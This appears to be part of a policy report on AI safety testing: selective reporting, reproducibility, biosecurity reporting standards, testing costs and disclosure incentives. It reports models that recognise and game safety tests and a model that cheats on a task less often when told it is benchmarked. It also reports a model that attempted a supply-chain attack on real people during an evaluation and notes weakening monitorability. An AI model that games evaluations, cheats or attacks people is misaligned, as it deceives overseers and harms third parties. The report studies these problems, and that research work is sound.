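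### How choosing results can mislead

A developer can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose it runs ten safety tests on a model whose true score on each is 80 out of 100. Each result also includes random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, from causes such as the choice of questions and chance variation in the model's answers. A typical set of results would be:

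72, 75, 77, 78, 79, 81, 82, 83, 85, 88

The average of all ten results is 80. If the developer publishes only the best three, the published average is (83 + 85 + 88) / 3, or about 85. A competitor with an equally safe model that published all ten results would appear about 5 points worse.

Running more tests increases the distortion. The best three of 20 such tests would average about 87. Free tools make extra tests cheap, so without a rule about what to publish, they give a developer more results to choose from.

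In this example the differences between tests are due to chance, but in practice they may reveal a real weakness. If a model scores 80 on nine hazards and 40 on the tenth, leaving out the tenth raises the average only from 76 to 80 but hides the result a regulator would most want to see. A team might leave it out without meaning to deceive anyone, because it suspects a fault in that test but hasn't checked the tests that went well as carefully.

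The studies described above can't show how often developers report results selectively. They identify which results are missing, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the missing results were worse. The pattern is consistent with selective reporting, particularly when a company stops publishing figures it used to publish, but the company may also have lost interest in the subject or moved to a better test.

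### Unpublished, or never run?

The main objection to all this evidence is that a developer may have run a test without publishing the result, which does happen. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). A week later, the card still hadn't appeared. A count of published results at that point would have included none for this model, although Google said it had done several kinds of testing.

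The transparency index supports the objection more broadly. When the researchers asked companies to fill in reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of it concerned data labour, computing power and usage policies rather than safety tests, but it shows that companies often have information they haven't published. Even a full report can describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for summarising published results, warns that its completeness scores don't measure how thorough the testing was.

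Blank cells are weak evidence that developers fail to run tests, but much stronger evidence that they fail to disclose results, a separate problem that a testing requirement is meant to fix. A hospital choosing between two models can't use results that developers haven't disclosed.

Several kinds of evidence could separate a hidden result from a missing test:

- Dated logs would show that a test ran, on which version of the model and before or after release.
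- A test plan that the developer deposited with an outsider in advance would show which results ought to exist, so that readers could notice if one went missing.
- An auditor with access to internal records could compare every test the company ran with those in the model card.
- Testimony from employees could reveal tests that the company cancelled or results that it withheld.

Rerunning the same test from outside is less useful for this purpose, because it can show that a model is unsafe but not whether the developer already knew.

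Auditors would probably give the most complete answer, because companies can be as selective about the logs and plans they publish as they are about results. For now, published accounts of outside testing often contain too little detail to help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Only some cards name the evaluators.

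### Model cards in late 2026

The largest developers' safety documents have improved since early 2025. When Google eventually published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* described Meta's card for Llama 4 as similar in length and detail. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google now says on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page that it publishes full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. A study of the cards alone would therefore miss some of Google's results.

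OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, contain results that a company trying only to look good would probably have left out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This disclosure partly advertises a powerful model. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and it is harder to see how that admission benefits the company commercially.

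The system card also has a public change log. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. The same day, it added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whereas a year and a half earlier it had published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

Such detail lets critics reach their own conclusions. A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, welcomes the reported gains in resistance to jailbreaks and in higher-risk situations, but its author worries about a model that misbehaves less often while getting better at hiding what it does.

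Some leading developers now publish unwelcome findings about dangerous capabilities, but the older pattern has not disappeared. NVIDIA still documents its capability tests in much more detail than its safety tests, and outsiders can't readily compare Anthropic's internal cybersecurity results with a competitor's. The AI Index tables stop at models from 2025, so they can't show whether the share of blank cells has changed since then. Developers still choose which tests to report, and they could publish less with the next model.

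## How good is the testing that open tools make possible?

Open tools make tests easier to run, but they don't ensure that outsiders can check the results. Almost all published scores omit at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Tests for serious hazards also need things the software doesn't include, such as a model without its safeguards, confidential questions and expert graders. A law could compel developers to provide some of these, but it couldn't stop models from recognising tests, which they often do as of late 2026.

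### Can anyone rerun a published test?

*Evaluation Cards*, the system for summarising published results, reports a June 2026 audit of its own database, which held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, then checked whether each came with the settings needed to repeat the test.

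For an ordinary test, the researchers looked for only two settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and the token limit caps the length of its answer, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model needs 3,000 tokens to work through a problem and the limit is 1,000, it will run out before it reaches an answer, and the tester will record a failure on a problem the model can solve. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the researchers also looked for a plan of the test and the limits on the run, but none of those tests included either. Altogether, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one setting.

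Developers published fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both. On average, the developers had given 0.0% of the settings and the third parties 16.6%.

Inspect logs the settings of every run, so a developer that uses it could publish them with almost no extra work.

The audit probably makes reporting look worse than it is, because the database copies many scores from leaderboards, and testers may have recorded their settings in logs or appendices that it didn't collect. The database also omits some published results and over-represents English-language tests and leading models.

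In the audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for, such as its purpose and known limitations. This low figure mostly reflects gaps in the database, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, a summary that separate software generates from a benchmark's papers and web pages. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and those without one scored 11%.

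The audit was lenient in another respect. Its list of settings omits the random seed and the hardware, so outsiders may be unable to repeat exactly even the 3.5% of combinations that passed.

### When testers disagree

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so readers had nothing to compare it with. That leaves about 900 pairs. The researchers flagged a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5%. They found disagreements in 7.2% of the pairs with several reports, but in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same metric. The second figure is probably the better guide, because the parties don't seem to have reported comparable scores for many of the 900 pairs.

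Some of the differences were large. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 84.7% according to one organisation and 98.9% according to another. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.

Different settings can produce gaps like these, but so can errors in the database. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may not have tested the same one. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, their software had matched only 77.4% correctly. Two runs of a 100-question test can also differ by more than the 5% threshold through chance alone.

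Outsiders do most of the public testing for safety. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the reporting on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is encouraging for open tools because it shows that third parties test safety without waiting for the developer. But it could also be low because developers rarely publish scores on shared safety tests, as the AI Index tables suggest.

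### What a biosecurity score leaves out

Even a reader who knows every test setting may not know what a score means. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. That would be fairly reassuring if human experts averaged 90% and alarming if they averaged 25%.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities so that readers can interpret the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria under six headings, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

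| Heading | Some of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, and what score would rule it in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how often the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and how the testers prompted the model |
| Performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
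| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, or why no such comparison is possible |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

Some of these details could help an attacker. The developer should give those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a clear account of a weak test can still meet the standard.

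Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives (for human or automated graders, for instance), and the comparison has 23 criteria in total. At least one report gave some or all of the information required for 16 of them, and no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full description of the elicitation, or the evidence that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

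The reports were also uneven from test to test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human baseline, readers could tell that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human baselines came from a harder version of the test, which makes that comparison too favourable to the model. A free harness would have produced the same Gemini scores, but somebody still had to recruit experts to take the tests.

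Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write the standard, and they concede that applying it involves judgement. They sent their assessments to the three companies and considered any objections. Their sample covers only spring 2025, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But they chose the three companies' reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so most other developers probably reported less.

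### Before and after safeguards

STREAM's question about active safeguards deserves particular attention. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block harmful answers. A test before these safeguards (or "mitigations") measures what a model is able to do, while a test afterwards measures what it will do for an ordinary user. Imagine that a tester puts the same 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen to three models:

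| Model | Useful answers before safeguards | Useful answers after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 60 |

If the developers published only the results after safeguards, A and B would look equally safe. But someone who jailbroke A, or stole its weights and trained away its refusals, could get it to answer 80 of the questions. The same person would get very little from B. If the developers published only the results before safeguards, A and C would look equally dangerous, although A's safeguards work well and C's barely work.

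According to the position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, leading companies rarely test their models both before and after adding safety mitigations, and the results they publish are often too vague to inform policy. The paper recommends requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies.

An outsider with a free harness and a paid account can fill in only the right-hand column for a closed model. Filling in the left-hand column requires the company's help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI could not have run that test with open tools alone, because it needed Anthropic to provide that version. Outsiders don't need a company's help with an open-weight model,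 because anyone can retrain it to stop refusing and then test it again.

### Access, effort and expertise

Few outsiders get that kind of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers like any other user. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, for example to a model's written reasoning or to internal documents. White-box access, which lets a tester examine the inside of the model, was still very limited.

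The same work proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give. Level 1 is the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An outsider running Inspect on a public model has none of the confidential information that even level 2 requires.

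Readers can't judge an audit without knowing its level or something equivalent. Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards for this purpose in 2025. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, an auditor would report the circumstances of the work, including limits on computing power and data, and whether anyone independent had reviewed it. The *Evaluation Cards* researchers hope to link their database to Audit Cards, but as of June 2026 there was no working system to link to yet.

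Elicitation takes money as well as access. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of completing each of 100 hacking tasks per attempt. If the tester allows one attempt per task, the agent completes about ten. With ten independent attempts per task, it completes about 65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65), but the test costs roughly ten times as much. The larger figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. A harness lets the tester choose either number of attempts, and a developer in a hurry may choose the cheaper test. Reed and colleagues quote OpenAI's acknowledgement that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities".

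Some tests can't be released openly. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, including specific steps in turning a pathogen into a weapon. Publishing them all would risk helping an attacker and would let other developers train on them. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test while the questions are private, and because Anthropic gave no example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed.

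Experts also have to write such questions and check the answers. A second model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but a virologist may need to judge whether the tested model's advice on a failed experiment would work. Red teaming also depends heavily on the skill of the people doing it. PyRIT can send a thousand attacks overnight, but a skilled attacker might still find one it misses.

Finally, testers need somewhere safe to run dangerous tests. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before it could resume most of the work around the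 start of October: tighter control over internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. AISI created Inspect and gives away advice on containing models. A small company using the same free software would probably find containment at least as hard.

### How public tests wear out

A public test becomes less useful once its questions get into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right without having seen them before. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 and gets 60% of the other 70 right, it will score 72.

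Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a refusal test. A developer that trained its model to refuse the exact requests in StrongREJECT could get an excellent score even if the model still answered similar requests worded differently. Nobody knows how many published scores contamination affects. The *Evaluation Cards* database records what testers did about it only as free text, if at all. *Evaluation Cards* ranks adding a proper field for this among the most important next steps.

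Even an uncontaminated test stops working once the best models reach the highest score it can usefully measure, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI tested o3 on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, in a format where the model picks one correct answer from several. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

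Saturation also removes one of the main uses of a biosecurity test, which is to help show that a model can't replace experts. A developer can reasonably argue this if its model does much worse than experts. Once the model matches them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did, the developer needs a harder test to make that argument. Open collections make it very easy to keep running old tests, but someone has to pay experts to write new ones.

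### When a model recognises the test

New test questions don't solve evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网 reported the next day that, in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. It didn't necessarily behave differently in those runs, since a model could raise the possibility and then carry on as it would have anyway.

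Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an alignment audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

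Hsu and Arnesen's OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, but in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose given was right or wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

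A much smaller experiment found that a model behaved better when it was told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line said that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

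The two findings may be compatible, because the extra line also described what the benchmark measured, and in the OpenAI study the stated purpose made the difference. If so, the size and direction of the error depend on the purpose each model infers for a test, so testers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The problem has spread beyond American models. Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none a few months earlier and were now close to their US counterparts. People who download an open-weight model to test it themselves therefore can't assume they have avoided the problem.

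A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

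### Which of these limits would a law share?

A law could address several of these problems by requiring developers to publish their settings, test models with and without safeguards, and give auditors confidential access. Developers can already do all of this. Elicitation would be harder to regulate, because a regulator would need considerable expertise to judge whether a developer had made the reasonable effort a law can demand.

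A law would also be limited by the supply of experts. If every developer suddenly needed virologists and skilled red-teamers, some would have to use less experienced people until more experts had trained. Requiring audits at levels 3 and 4 would not make them possible either, because nobody yet knows how to carry them out.

Compulsory tests could become less useful faster than voluntary ones. If a law named a public benchmark, every developer would know the questions in advance and have a strong reason to train on them. The law might also keep requiring the benchmark long after models had saturated it. A regulator could avoid much of this by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the questions' quality.

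Evaluation awareness would affect a compulsory test just as much as a voluntary one. A regulator that ran peralice's task with the extra line would have recorded cheating in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line.

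## Why would a developer run a test that no one requires?

A developer has reason to run a voluntary test if it expects to gain more than the test costs. Free tools lower the cost, so they should lead some developers that were already close to testing to do it. But a developer may hold back because it fears that testing will delay a release or produce a bad result, and free tools do little to reduce either risk.

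### What a safety test costs

Testing has four costs: building the test, running it, delaying the release until the test is finished, and dealing with a bad result. The expected cost of a bad result is its probability multiplied by what it would cost the company in repairs, lost sales or lawsuits. For example, a 10% chance of a $5 million loss is an expected cost of $500,000.

Building a good test can be expensive. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. A developer that downloads a finished test pays none of this, but it may get little use from the test because models seem to beat most such benchmarks within months. A free harness such as Inspect also saves some programming. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, used Inspect but still needed its own software to calculate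 costs in dollars and combine the tests into one suite.

Free tools don't pay for the computing power that a test uses. The bill is highest for AI agents, which may take many steps over each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected these figures in April:

| Test | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent tries to fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
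| GAIA | One agent works through a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models each take nine benchmarks once | about $40,000 |

A single run doesn't reliably show how an agent usually behaves, and repeating the test in the last row eight times would cost about $320,000. Cost can limit even a project set up to run such tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't try one Claude model on a web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

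These benchmarks measure skill rather than safety, but testing whether an agent can break into a network also involves long tasks, so it probably costs about as much.

These are small sums for a large developer. Running one model through all nine benchmarks eight times costs about $36,000, a ninth of the $320,000. That is less than 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. Frequent testing during development costs more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass of a single coding benchmark cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models, so 30 passes would cost over $66,000.

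Outsiders feel these costs much more. Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and even government institutes now run out of money before they run into technical problems. Cheaper substitutes exist for some purposes. *PACE* (2026) uses simpler tests to predict agents' scores on four benchmarks, with an average error below 4%, for under 1% of the full cost. It ranks two models correctly about 85% of the time, which is good enough for a rough check but not for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

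Delaying a release can cost far more than the test itself. METR notes that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and studies with human participants take longer. In one study, the research group Active Site had 153 novices do laboratory work over eight weeks, some with a language model and the rest with only the internet. The models didn't significantly improve success across the three core tasks, which surprised many experts. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out.

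If a new model would earn its developer $1 million a day, waiting eight weeks for such a study would cost $56 million, nearly 30 times its price. METR therefore suggests running these studies about twice a year, separately from releases. That would avoid most of the delay, but it works only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. METR also thinks a shortage of skilled staff limits these studies more than cost does.

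### Two developers and a free tool

Two imaginary developers show how the four costs interact. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from testing | 500 | 150 |
| Building the tool | 200 | 200 |
| Running the test | 100 | 50 |
| Delay and expected bad news | 500 | 50 |
| Total cost | 800 | 300 |
| Total cost with a free tool | 600 | 100 |
| Tests without a free tool? | No | No |
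| Tests with a free tool? | No | Yes |

The free tool saves each developer 200, but only B decides to test as a result. A would benefit from testing more than three times as much as B, but its costs would still exceed that benefit by 100.

Developer B has little to fear from the result, perhaps because its model is too weak to be dangerous. If that is typical, the developers who use free tools will mostly be those whose tests find nothing alarming. Developer A could have more to fear for a harmless reason, such as a very profitable release date, but it could also be the developer that most needs to test.

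Now suppose a law fines developers 1,000 for not testing. If the chance of being caught is p, A expects to lose 1,000 × p by skipping the test and 100 by running it, so it will test if p exceeds 10%. Without the free tool, A would lose 300 by testing, and p would have to exceed 30%. The tool therefore lets a regulator get the same result with much less enforcement, but the fine is still needed.

The same fine would not make A test if delay and bad news would cost it 5,000 instead of 500. Testing would then leave A 4,600 worse off, so it would rather pay the 1,000 fine even if it were certain to be caught. The calculation also assumes that the law specifies a proper test, because a developer that wants only to avoid the fine will run the cheapest test the law accepts.

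### Would buyers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that a developer with a test result will publish it even if no law requires this. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of closed boxes, each of which holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them.

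Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them publishes. Buyers will assume every model scores 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining developers now average 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to publish, and then everyone above 12.5. Eventually only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, the law would only need to punish false claims.

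Grossman's argument holds only if buyers can easily check a claim after the sale, sellers can't get away with lying, and buyers know that the seller knows the answer. Publishing must also have almost no downside for the seller. If it hurt a developer as much as losing 10 points, for instance because competitors learned something useful, every developer with a score below 20 would stay silent. A developer with a score of 20 would be left with 10 after publishing, which is also the average score of the silent developers.

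*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that a seller discloses everything if buyers can detect that it is withholding something. If buyers can absorb only a few results, the seller reports the best ones. Milgrom's buyers aren't fooled, because they know how many results exist. If a developer ran ten tests and published only scores of 83, 85 and 88, they would assume that the other seven scores were 83 or lower. Readers of a model card usually can't make that correction because they don't know how many tests the developer ran.

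Finally, buyers must care enough about the hazard to pay for safety. A travel company will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't misstate its refund policy. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help with bioweapons, because almost all the harm would fall on other people. The argument would therefore be weakest for the hazards that most worry governments, even if every other condition held.

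### When buyers can't tell whether a result exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers explanations of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business itself. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) sets out the best-known one. Investors can't distinguish firms that have no information from firms that are hiding it, so a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with nothing to disclose. Firms publish only results above a threshold, which falls as investors become more confident that firms have the information.

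Outsiders face the same uncertainty about AI developers. To see how much it matters, take the evenly spread scores again and suppose a share p of developers have tested. At the threshold score t, a developer gets the same value from publishing as from staying silent, so t must equal the average score of all silent developers, tested and untested:

t = [50(1 − p) + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

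The solution is t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Developers that have tested | Lowest score that a developer would publish |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Because scores are evenly spread, the right-hand column is also the percentage of tested developers that hide their result. When half of all developers have tested, 41% of those hide their result, or about 21% of all developers. When 90% have tested, 24% of those hide it, or about 22% of all developers. Getting more developers to test lowers the share of tested developers that hide their result, but the total number of hidden results hardly changes until nearly everyone tests.

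Developers also have a reason to test because they can hide a bad score. When half have tested, a developer that tests secretly can publish any score above 41 and otherwise stay silent, in which case buyers still value it at 41. Its value then averages 59, about 17 points more than if it hadn't tested. A law that required developers to publish every result, but not to test, would remove that gain. Buyers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested and would value it at the average of 50. Testing would also bring 50 on average, so a disclosure law on its own could discourage testing.

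### How open tools could help

Open tools could make it harder for a developer to pretend it has no test results. If a respected test is free and takes an afternoon to run, buyers can reasonably suspect that a silent developer has run it and disliked the score. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether a firm holds information. Public logs or a register of planned tests could let buyers know whether a developer has results.

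Outsiders can also run the test and publish the score, as Anthropic did with Petri on its competitors' models. A developer gains little by hiding a result that anyone can reproduce for a few hundred dollars. But outsiders can test a model only after its release, and usually only with its safeguards on.

The prospect of outside testing may delay disclosure. In the model that Libgober and colleagues analyse, outside news is sometimes accurate and sometimes noise. A firm with a poor result has some reason to wait, because the outside news may be wrong in its favour. This effect grows as the outside source becomes more likely to be accurate, because the firm can then leave outsiders to reveal the truth. But once unfavourable news comes out, it encourages firms to disclose. This suggests that outside testers would prompt developers to disclose more results after a release than before it.

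The many blanks in Stanford's AI Index suggest that AI developers so far don't expect buyers to punish them for nondisclosure, and download figures for open-weight models give little sign that users reward disclosure. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in other markets too. Makers of healthier food tend to adopt voluntary nutrition labels and makers of less healthy food often don't, whereas compulsory labels change what people buy.

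### Customers, insurers, investors and courts

Others, such as customers and insurers, can also give a developer a reason to test. With its free tool, Developer A would lose only 100 by testing, so it would test for any contract or discount worth more than that. Without the tool, it would need more than 300. Free tools therefore make private pressure more effective, just as they reduce the enforcement that a law needs. Theory can only identify who would have a reason to demand a test. The best evidence that such pressure works would be a developer that ran its first safety test because a customer or insurer demanded one, as documented in a contract.

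Customers have the most direct influence. One commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that helping to sell the product was among the few reasons evaluations got done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies suffer the damage. Both the agencies and the provider can reduce the number of accidents by paying for more safety training, which may include red teaming.

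Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it pays for an improvement before it negotiates its fees and then has to share the benefit. As a simplified example, suppose an improvement costs the provider 100 and saves the agencies 150. If the provider can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it gets 75 and loses 25, so it won't make the improvement, even though the industry as a whole would gain 50.

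In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation can reduce safety investment. The models make different assumptions about costs and competition, so neither establishes how a real testing law would work. Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which customers have the least reason to pay to prevent.

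Public buyers can demand more testing than most customers can. A government department can make a test a condition of a contract and refuse to pay without the results, and it may care about harm to the public as well as to itself. For a supplier that wants the contract, that condition is close to a legal duty. But it doesn't bind a developer that sells only to private customers or gives its model away, and a department buying a tool to summarise documents may never ask for a test of whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon.

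Insurers have a financial interest in finding out how risky a model is before they cover it. If an insurer offered A a discount of 150 for passing a test, A's gain would rise to 650 and A would test. But to set the discount sensibly, the insurer needs to know how well the test predicts claims, and rare disasters leave few past claims to learn from. The insurer may find it easier to exclude the hazard from the policy, which would leave the developer uninsured against it and with no extra reason to test.

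Investors want to know about hidden dangers before they buy shares. Once they own them, they also bear the cost of a delayed release or an embarrassing result. They might therefore push for a confidential test, which could lead the company to fix a problem without telling anyone else.

**Liability**, the duty to pay for harm one causes, could in principle make a developer care about everyone its model might hurt. Suppose a test would let A remove a 2-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. If the courts would make A pay in full, testing saves it an expected $200,000, more than its $100,000 shortfall. But if A is worth only $20 million, it can pay no more than that, and the expected saving falls to $40,000. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the damage a small company can pay for. Victims may also struggle to prove which model was involved, or that a test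 would have prevented the harm.

Penalties for hiding dangers can also make it safer not to look for them. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that included its failure to report safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug. Drug companies can't avoid that kind of penalty by refusing to run trials, because regulators won't approve a new drug without them. An AI developer with no duty to test can avoid having a damaging result by not running the test.

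## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises to test?

Companies have a mixed record. Most of the largest developers test their models, and some let governments test them before release, but few have publicly shown that they kept all their promises. Several have also weakened the promise that could be hardest to keep, which was to stop if a model proved too dangerous.

A public promise can give a developer a reason to test even when customers and insurers give it none, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. This works only if outsiders can find out that the developer broke it.

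### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders red-team their models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, to publish safety evaluations, and to protect model weights from theft. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could release a weaker model untested without breaking its commitments.

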